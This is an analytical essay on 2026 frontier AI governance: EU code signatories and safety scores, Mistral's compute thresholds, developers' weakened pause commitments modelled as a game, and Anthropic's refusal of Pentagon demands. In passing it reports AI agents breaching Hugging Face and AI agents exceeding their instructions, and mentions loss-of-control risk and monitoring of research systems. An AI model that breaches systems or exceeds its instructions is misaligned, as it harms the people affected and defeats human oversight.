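New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

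### Who signed the EU code

The table compares each company's position on the code with two results from the Future of Life Institute's Index. Overall scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | EU code | Grade for safety framework | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Signed | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed (as Google) | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Refused | C− | 1.32 |
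| Z.ai | Not signed | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Signed | F | 0.33 |

The top three companies all signed the EU code of practice, but so did Mistral, and Meta did better than Mistral without signing. A signature is weak evidence of a company's priorities because it also brings commercial benefits. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

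Meta said that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path, according to Kroet (2025). It also complained about legal uncertainty and requirements that went beyond the Act. A company could reasonably object to a long code, part of which concerns copyright, and still care about safety. But xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest as "overreach", TechInformed reports, and Meta could have done the same. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must find its own way to show that it does.

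By September 2026, the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still included neither Meta nor any Chinese developer. Chinese companies that offer models in the EU have the same legal duties as other companies that do so, and some received the Commission's August requests.

### Whether the duties cover Mistral

Mistral's documents do not say whether its latest large model, Large 4, counts as having systemic risk, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. An outsider can make a rough estimate. Training a model takes about

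C = 6 × N × D

calculations, where N is the number of parameters active at any one time and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Mistral's previous large model, Large 3, has 41 billion active parameters, according to Mistral AI. It would therefore reach 10²⁵ calculations after about 41 trillion tokens. Large 4 has about 50 billion active parameters and would get there after about 33 trillion. Other developers have reported using between 15 and 40 trillion tokens, so both models are near the threshold.

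Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which would take about 100 days to perform 10²⁵ calculations at 40 percent of their rated speed. Large 4 used 3,800 newer chips, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*, and these could do it in about a month. Only Mistral knows how long it ran the chips, but Large 4 probably exceeds the threshold, while Large 3 could be on either side.

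If Large 3 passed the threshold, Mistral had to notify the Commission around the time the model launched in December 2025, and then had four weeks under the code to finish a safety framework. Neither model qualifies for the extra time that older models get. Large 4 came out after enforcement began, so the Commission could already fine Mistral for a breach. Unless Mistral's annual turnover exceeds €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, which is half a percent of the €3 billion it raised in September and would hurt it far less than losing access to the European market.

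California's law, which requires companies to publish a full safety framework, probably does not cover Mistral, because Mistral's 3,800 chips would have needed about ten months to reach the law's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. EU law does cover Mistral, but it lets the company show most of its framework only to officials.

### What Mistral has published

Mistral has published some safety material. It provides technical documentation and an "AI Governance Hub", according to Red Hot Cyber. In *Child abuse prevention*, Mistral commits to principles for preventing child sexual abuse. In August 2026 it released Shieldstral, a free model that other developers can use to detect unsafe content.

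Mistral also released Large 4 in stages, offering a hosted preview on 6 October and publishing the weights on 29 October. In between, it said it was testing the model with security companies and state authorities. It acknowledged that Large 4 could make real cyberattacks easier and reported that the model refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests. These disclosures are more than most Chinese developers publish about a new model.

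None of this amounts to a safety framework for extreme risks, although the child-abuse principles show that Mistral could write and publish safety commitments.

### Why Mistral came last

The law's timing explains part of Mistral's result. The Index used evidence up to 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone. A company that expected no penalty before August had little legal reason to hurry, even though its duties had begun in August 2025.

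But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were on the same European timetable and did much better. California's law also applied to them from January, but all three had published frameworks before that law existed. Mistral had also signed the Seoul Commitments, and the framework it promised there was 16 months late when the Index's evidence collection ended. No known law prevented Mistral from publishing it on time.

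Another possible explanation is that the Index rewards companies for publishing. Mistral could have sent the AI Office a thorough framework that the graders never saw. It also didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey of the graded companies about their safety practices, although Z.ai, which has far less money, did.

Publishing a framework would not have been enough for Mistral to pass, though. The overall score is the average of the grades in six areas. If Mistral had published a framework as good as Meta's, its grade in that area would have risen from about 0 to 1.7, adding 0.28 to the average. Mistral would have scored about 0.61, ahead of DeepSeek but still failing. Publishing might have raised other grades as well, but Mistral also failed on current harms, where the graders relied heavily on outside tests of the models. Mistral's models did much worse on those tests than most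 competitors' did.

The remaining explanation is that Mistral gives extreme risks low priority. In February 2026 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismissed such risks as science fiction and called warnings about them a calculated distraction, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l’appello a rallentare di Amodei* reports that Mensch answered "Don't pace" when Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September. He also told CNBC that the American safety debate was a cover for his rivals' "negligence" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*).

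ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026) reports that Mensch told a French radio station in October that the main danger was two or three companies controlling the technology. He also said that recent cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions were failures of design and supervision. This may be his honest opinion, but it also suits a company that sells itself as an alternative to the American giants. If those incidents were failures of supervision, Mistral has reason to explain how it supervises its own agents.

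Mistral wants its Large 4 model to refuse security tasks much less often than closed frontier models do, according to Gerke's *Large 4*. On one test of finding and exploiting software flaws, it scored 82 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The American models scored low because they declined tasks, not because they lacked the ability. Mistral's choice helps people who defend computer systems, since they need to study attacks, but anyone can now download Large 4 and retrain it to refuse even less.

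The best defence of Mistral is that its models are less capable than the leading ones and so less dangerous. The safety chapter's drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models the chapter was for, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. At least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher than Large 4 on a general index of ability, so releasing it may add little to what attackers already have. This defence is weakest for cyberattacks, because Large 4 is best at hacking. It also doesn't explain why Mistral promised a framework and then didn't publish one.

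Mistral's lobbying is consistent with giving safety a low priority. In 2023 it argued that the AI Act should regulate uses of AI instead of the underlying models, and the French, German and Italian governments proposed to let developers of those models regulate themselves. In July 2025, weeks before the Act's duties for those developers took effect, Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, joined other European executives in asking for a two-year delay. A small company might oppose these rules only because it can't afford lawyers and testers as easily as Google can. But Mistral can hardly blame the law for its weak record on extreme risks, because it lobbied against stricter requirements.

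Low priority is the best explanation for Mistral's record, which had no legal consequences because enforcement started late. If Mistral publishes a framework now that the Commission can fine it, that would suggest the company was waiting until it faced a penalty. If the AI Office has had a framework on file since early 2026, that would be evidence that outsiders judged Mistral too harshly.

### Safety frameworks before and after the laws

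All five companies that have published safety frameworks did so before any law required one. The table gives the date of each company's first framework and describes the latest version in the Index.

| Company | First framework | Latest version in the Index | Outside audit | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | April 2026 | Yearly check that it followed its own procedures | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" |
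| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 | Security measures only | Company leaders, whom a board committee can overrule |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | April 2026 | None described | No specific person or body named |
| Meta | February 2025 | April 2026 | None described | The chief AI officer |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | None described | Not specified |

Meta and xAI published the first versions of their safety frameworks around the deadline in the Seoul pledge, so the pledge probably influenced them more than the law did. But the AI Act was already law by then, and both companies knew that duties were coming.

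The laws clearly affected what companies wrote later. Besides its own safety policy, Anthropic now has a "Frontier Compliance Framework", last updated in March 2026. The framework covers the same four kinds of risk as the EU code and defines serious harm using California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic says its own policy uses "catastrophic" for much worse events, such as threats to human existence. The law therefore made Anthropic set out plans for smaller disasters than its own policy was written to address. Some of these plans are still thin, and Anthropic describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory.

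Meta refused to sign the code, but its new framework borrows from it. Under the code, people responsible for risk should have adequate "human, financial and computational resources", and Meta promises almost exactly the same to its director of alignment and risk. Meta's promise to let employees report dangers to public health or safety closely follows the wording of SB 53.

The evaluation group METR (2025) has published a sample framework that marks which passages come from the EU code, so a company could borrow that wording and assemble a respectable document without changing how it tests a model. It matters more whether companies' frameworks now make it harder to release a dangerous model.

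There was some progress on thresholds. Meta now uses scores on hacking tests to decide when a model needs closer examination, and it has added loss of control to the risks it covers. But it discloses no comparable thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Google added manipulation and some risks from using models inside the company, but its thresholds still describe dangerous abilities without giving numbers. A vague threshold lets a company decide, after seeing the test results, that the model hasn't reached it.

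Companies made less progress on audits and authority. Anthropic promises a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its models are safe. Illinois's audit requirement may push other companies to do at least as much. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers. xAI has no rule linking a failed test to a decision to stop a release, so the Index's experts called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". In the same period, several companies weakened their promises to pause development.

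Differences between companies are evidence that the laws leave them a lot of choice. Under the part of the EU code that Anthropic and xAI both signed, companies are supposed to assign clear responsibility for systemic risks. Anthropic names the people who approve a release, but xAI's framework doesn't name anyone.

It is hard to tell how much either law achieved because the EU duties and SB 53 took effect within five months of each other, while AI models were becoming much more capable and Meta had new leadership for its AI work. OpenAI is a useful exception because its public framework did not visibly change when either law took effect. The Index lists no new version after April 2025. That version dropped persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracks most closely, three months before the EU code made manipulation one of its four standard risks. OpenAI may have given the AI Office a fuller document,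 in which case the public framework is a poor guide to what the law changed.

### Effects outside the EU

The EU's rules on testing can affect users everywhere, because a developer usually builds one model for the whole world and assesses its risks before release. Anthropic's compliance framework, for example, covers both EU and California law, and the company has one policy for reporting incidents under both. A developer can easily block an image request in one country, as X promised to do with Grok, but a test for biological risks applies to the model wherever it is used.

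It can be hard to tell whether EU rules caused a precaution that a company applies worldwide, as with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the model to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that the EU's guidance recommends such staged, vetted access. Anthropic said it wanted to prevent misuse and give defenders time to prepare. It might have done the same without the code, since its first safety framework predates the code by almost two years. It is similarly unclear whether EU rules led to DeepSeek's policy of December 2026.

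Companies can also respond to European rules by withholding their models from European users. The licence for Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Everyone else could download the model, with no additional safeguards.

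## The pause commitments that US developers weakened

In their first safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta promised to stop developing or releasing models they could not make safe. All four have since weakened those promises. Anthropic, which has given the fullest explanation, says that because no law makes its competitors stop, a company that pauses alone falls behind without making anyone safer.

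The companies say they are constrained by the lack of a rule. This could be a real constraint, because no company can pass a law by itself. But outsiders can't check the claim by reading a law, so they have to consider what the companies would lose by pausing and whether they have supported the rules they say are missing.

### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, each with stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic (2023) wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly, but a footnote ruled out treating a catastrophic risk as acceptable just because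 other companies' models already posed one. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in place by May 2025, still committed the company to "pause training" if its security was inadequate for a more capable model. But it also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If Anthropic did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

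Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of others from stricter safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the model is safe, or if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither promise applies when the race is close and at least one relevant competitor lacks strong safety measures.

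In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy doesn't require it. Any company is free to do that, so these additions restore little of the original promise.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. The first is that its danger thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that doesn't prove they are dangerous, and stronger models are available by the time laboratory trials finish. The second is "an anti-regulatory political climate", in which the federal government has put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. The third is that a company can hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report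 which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter about competition, telling Time that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

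Only part of this concerns missing regulation, because thresholds would be just as ambiguous under a strict law. The difficulty of meeting the top security standard is a good reason to ask the government for help. It is a weak reason to drop the pledge, because Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to pause if it couldn't meet its own requirements.

The timing also counts against a simple version of the claim. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 was law when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, but both applied to it by the time it withdrew the promise. Anthropic was therefore willing to promise a pause when it faced less regulation than it does now. Its expectations had changed more than the rules. It writes that it had hoped governments would be coordinating on safeguards by the time models became this capable.

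Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless developers carry on, "has not yet arisen", though it expects to face it later. It introduced its current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse without waiting for anyone else, at what it calls reasonable cost.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change, says Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding "on more than a dozen occasions". A promise that a company can revise as soon as keeping it becomes burdensome isn't strong evidence of the company's priorities.

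### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI changed its policy ten months before Anthropic dropped its general promise. Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI would not release a model whose risk remained above "medium" with safeguards in place, or keep developing one whose risk remained "critical". In April 2025 it replaced these limits with two capability thresholds, at which it judges whether its safeguards are good enough to proceed. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a "High" model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks before release, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development.

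The new version also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, but the conditions in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are stricter than that summary suggests. OpenAI must first confirm that another developer has built or released such a system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's unsafe system raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

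Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, provided for pausing development or release, or taking other protective steps, if a model approached a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company added that whether it adopted these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because one company's security does much less good if others remain insecure. Meta's framework of February 2025 called for stopping development of a model at critical risk. But a model counted as critical only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so the promise might not have applied if a rival already had an equally dangerous model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google has since effectively voided its pause commitments, and Meta has retreated from its own.

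Four companies under the same law weakened their pause commitments, which could reflect either a shared legal constraint or a shared commercial interest. Google and OpenAI acted before Anthropic dropped its general promise, so Anthropic's decision can't have caused theirs. Each company can now cite the others' conditional promises to justify its own.

### The argument as a game

Suppose companies A and B each have a model they can't yet make safe, and each must decide whether to pause or continue. Pausing lowers a company's payoff by 1 because it loses time. A company that pauses alone loses another 3 in market position and influence, and its rival gains 3. Each company that continues creates a risk that lowers both companies' payoffs by 2. The first number in each cell of the table is A's payoff and the second is B's.

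| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | −1, −1 | −6, 1 |
| A continues | 1, −6 | −4, −4 |

A does better by continuing, whether B pauses (1 instead of −1) or continues (−4 instead of −6). The same is true for B, so both continue and each gets −4, although each would get a better result, −1, if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

More generally, let c be the cost of pausing, ℓ the extra loss from pausing alone, and d the harm that each company's model adds. A company does better by continuing if

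d < c + ℓ

and both companies prefer a joint pause to a race if c < 2d. When both conditions hold, missing regulation is a real constraint. In the example, a law that fined any company more than 2 for continuing would make pausing the better choice for both.

This result depends on the numbers, and with some others the constraint would be only an excuse. If A has a long lead or needs only a short pause, ℓ may be close to zero. Pausing alone then gives A −3, which is better than the −4 from racing, so pausing is worthwhile for A even without a law.

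Rivals might also follow a pause. Suppose B continues if A does, but pauses with probability q if A pauses. A's expected payoff from pausing is then −6 + 5q, so pausing beats racing if q is above 0.4. A company that says nobody would follow could test that prediction by pausing briefly.

The value of d depends partly on a company's priorities. If A put the harm from its own model at 5, it would pause whatever B did. Two companies in the same market could therefore disagree about whether competition "forces" them to continue, because one cares more about the harm.

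How much harm a second unsafe model adds also depends on the type of risk. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it, so a second adds fairly little. With loss of control, each model could cause a separate accident. If two models each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 19 percent, almost double the risk from one model. Anthropic's argument that its own contribution would be small is therefore stronger for misuse than for loss of control.

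Anthropic also claims that a lone pause could leave the world less safe because careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research, which is a stronger claim than the game requires. It assumes that Anthropic's presence at the frontier improves how other developers behave. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, which is some evidence for this. But a company with that much influence can also lower standards by weakening its own commitments, and its presence may speed up the race.

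### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI has since slowed down without waiting for its competitors. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its upcoming Astra model. The announcement came after AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays", and that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as what it monitored.

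No known law required the pause, and no competitor had agreed to stop. OpenAI later released Astra and remained one of the leading developers, which is good evidence that a leading company can pause for a few weeks without losing that position. It is much weaker evidence about a year-long pause. The breach had also given OpenAI its own reasons to act, including legal liability.

### Unilateral red lines

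The Future of Life Institute's experts reject the companies' conditions. They describe the changes as a "moving goalpost" and argue that Anthropic's retreat "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They believe a promise to pause should bind a company whatever its competitors do, because waiting for competitors to pause encourages a race to the bottom.

A conditional promise can still be useful. If A will pause whenever B does, B no longer needs to fear pausing alone. But two companies that each promise to pause if the other does can both keep their promises by continuing. For both to pause, one has to stop first or a government has to make them stop together. Anthropic's condition is also hard to meet because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its promise.

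The experts' proposal works best where a company has time to spare or its own model adds a lot of risk. In a close race where rivals wouldn't follow, a company that held to a red line might lose its position and reduce the total danger only slightly. The company might then abandon the red line when it mattered. A promise to pause for a fixed period, say a month, would be easier to keep and would give competitors a chance to follow.

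### What the companies lobbied for

Lobbying records make Anthropic's explanation more credible than OpenAI's. In June 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September. The Index's experts rated the company's policy engagement as generally positive.

Endorsing SB 53 required little of Anthropic, because the law mainly makes developers publish and follow their own frameworks, which Anthropic already did. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was a harder test because it would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Anthropic asked legislators to narrow the enforcement that the bill allowed before any harm had occurred. It then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but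 did not fully endorse it. The governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic's record therefore supports its explanation more strongly for transparency rules than for binding limits.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and, according to the Index's experts, SB 53. They say it later promoted "reverse federalism", the idea that matching state laws can lead to a national standard, and changed its position on Illinois legislation within a month. They also point to its connection with Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict state rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among the fund's largest donors. A company could sincerely prefer one federal law to fifty state ones, but that preference would be more convincing if the company insisted on an equally strict federal law before the state laws disappeared.

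The experts call Google "largely uncooperative on policy", although Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause. They describe Meta's stance towards safety regulation as adversarial, but note that its attitude to the risks has changed under new leadership. Neither company's record fits well with the idea that it would pause if the law required every developer to do so.

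### The 2026 proposals for pacing

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The Future of Life Institute notes that both set the condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop together under verifiable terms. Neither company defined what would start or end a pause.

In September Amodei called for slower progress and committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside testers who would work inside the company and be free to publish their findings. Constantin reports that Amodei also asked Washington to mediate safety talks between competitors or grant a narrow exemption from antitrust law. That law might get in the way of a joint pause. Although it lets a company pause alone, an agreement between rivals to hold back products could bring a lawsuit. Constantin points out that much of what Amodei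 wanted was already binding in the EU, which Amodei's essay did not mention. This weakens the claim that leading developers have no common rules, although European law doesn't impose a joint pause.

Amodei went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. It also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text.

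Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to benefit themselves, often by burdening smaller rivals. The suspicion is reasonable, since established developers can afford evaluators more easily than newcomers can, and a slower race would help whoever is ahead. But a power to block risky training would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. In its February policy, Anthropic also asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. If Anthropic supported a bill that did so and accepted a delay to one of its own models, the charge would be much weaker. OpenAI's proposal is harder to judge, because an agreement between developers may never become enforceable law.

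### Competition with China

Even a strict American law would not stop Chinese developers from continuing, unless they wanted to sell in the United States. Amodei wrote in September that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian countries. In the game, a larger lead lowers ℓ, the loss from pausing alone. Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible, which would also benefit Anthropic commercially.

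Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argued in December 2026 that no US lead over China would feel large enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, and none had a clear answer. Chinese models have consistently been months behind on benchmarks, yet people keep finding other reasons to think that China is catching up.

Qian examines several of these reasons and finds them weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its developers lack the advanced chips to use it. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. China's supposed advantage in raw data matters less as developers use more of their computing power for later stages of training, which need specialised data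 that Chinese companies still buy. Qian concludes that unless people confront the underlying anxiety, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

This is a strong objection to anyone who cites China without saying how large a US lead would be enough, because no evidence could satisfy them. But it doesn't prove that the current lead is enough. Chinese developers could shorten it by stealing model weights or training on American models' answers, and benchmarks may miss militarily important abilities.

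Webster estimated in August that the leading Chinese open models were about six months behind American models. OpenAI's proposed two-week pause would use up less than a tenth of that lead, so competition with China is a poor excuse for refusing a pause of that length. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a third and a half. If American developers waited that long before each new generation and didn't regain the time, they would lose their lead after two or three models.

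## US security orders and military demands on Anthropic

Anthropic's weaker pause policy took effect on 24 February 2026. On the same day Amodei met US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who told him to give up two limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic kept the limits and lost its Pentagon contracts. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models, and the company obeyed. Refusing Hegseth's demand is good evidence of Anthropic's priorities because the company knew it could be expensive, but obeying the Commerce Department's order is almost no evidence of them because nearly any company would have done the same.

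### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

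At the February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He would also stop it from working with any federal agency or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Or he might try to get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

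Amodei refused publicly two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current AI is too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. On surveillance, he pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life.

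Zeale reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the Pentagon wanted Claude for either purpose and said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. If that is right, the limits would have barely restricted the military, and the dispute was mainly about who decides how it may use Claude. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call the company in real time to request an exception. Commanders have good reason to reject that. But the limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor switch it off.

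### What the refusal cost

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

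The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. A judge in California suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government in August. The judge found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them, had given it no chance to respond and had misused the first law. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

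The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but other federal agencies may use it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings before.

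How much the refusal reveals depends on what Anthropic expected to lose. Let v be the value a company puts on keeping its limits, L the loss if the government carries out its threat, p the chance that this happens and g any commercial gain from refusing, such as customers' goodwill. The company refuses if

v + g > p·L

so a refusal shows that v is greater than p·L − g. Suppose Anthropic saw a 50 percent chance of losing $3 billion and expected goodwill worth $0.5 billion. Its refusal would then show that it valued the two limits at more than $1 billion.

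Those figures are invented, and Anthropic's expectations are not public. The company may have thought the harshest measures unlikely to survive in court, which would lower p. On the day Hegseth announced them, it argued in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that he had no authority over contractors' other business. Refusing may also have helped it keep staff who had joined because of its stance on safety. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, though the judge gave this little weight because by then she had suspended the measures.

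Even so, Anthropic risked far more than the contract by refusing. Before Hegseth made his threats, Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so Anthropic was already willing to lose the $200 million contract. The threats raised the possible loss to billions of dollars. Anthropic's refusal despite them is stronger evidence of its priorities than its endorsement of SB 53.

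### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Other developers faced the same demand, because in January Hegseth had told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. xAI reportedly accepted that standard for classified work shortly before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April that allowed any lawful government purpose. The agreement included wording against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gave Google no veto over military decisions.

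OpenAI also accepted "all lawful purposes", but said its contract contained protections, including a ban on its models independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using data the government had bought. Amodei had told Anthropic's staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", according to a leaked memo that the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes.

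The criticism is fairer for weapons than for surveillance. The Pentagon can change its own policy on autonomous weapons, which would also change OpenAI's limit, whereas Anthropic wanted a limit that would stay in place. On surveillance, OpenAI's added wording covers much of what worried Amodei. OpenAI may have negotiated better, or the Pentagon may have offered it terms that it had refused Anthropic because OpenAI was more cooperative.

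All three companies could have refused, so their agreement is some evidence that they cared less about these limits than Anthropic did. When xAI accepted, the known consequence of refusing was a lost contract. By April, however, Google had seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. The California judge concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably to deter other AI companies and contractors. Google's agreement is therefore weaker evidence of its priorities than the same agreement would have been in January.

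### The military work that continued

Anthropic's refusal was narrow. In the statement rejecting the Pentagon's demand, Amodei emphasised that the military used Claude for operational planning and cyber operations, and called partially autonomous weapons vital to defending democracy. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical, and offered to help make them more reliable. So Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly about today's technology, and could disappear as models improve.

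The company also put no such limit on surveillance of foreigners, so its rule doesn't protect someone in Brazil or Germany. A commenter on a forum copy of *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) noted that the dispute concerned only domestic mass surveillance. A government can use domestic surveillance to entrench its own power, which gives Anthropic a reason to treat it differently, but mass surveillance can still harm people abroad.

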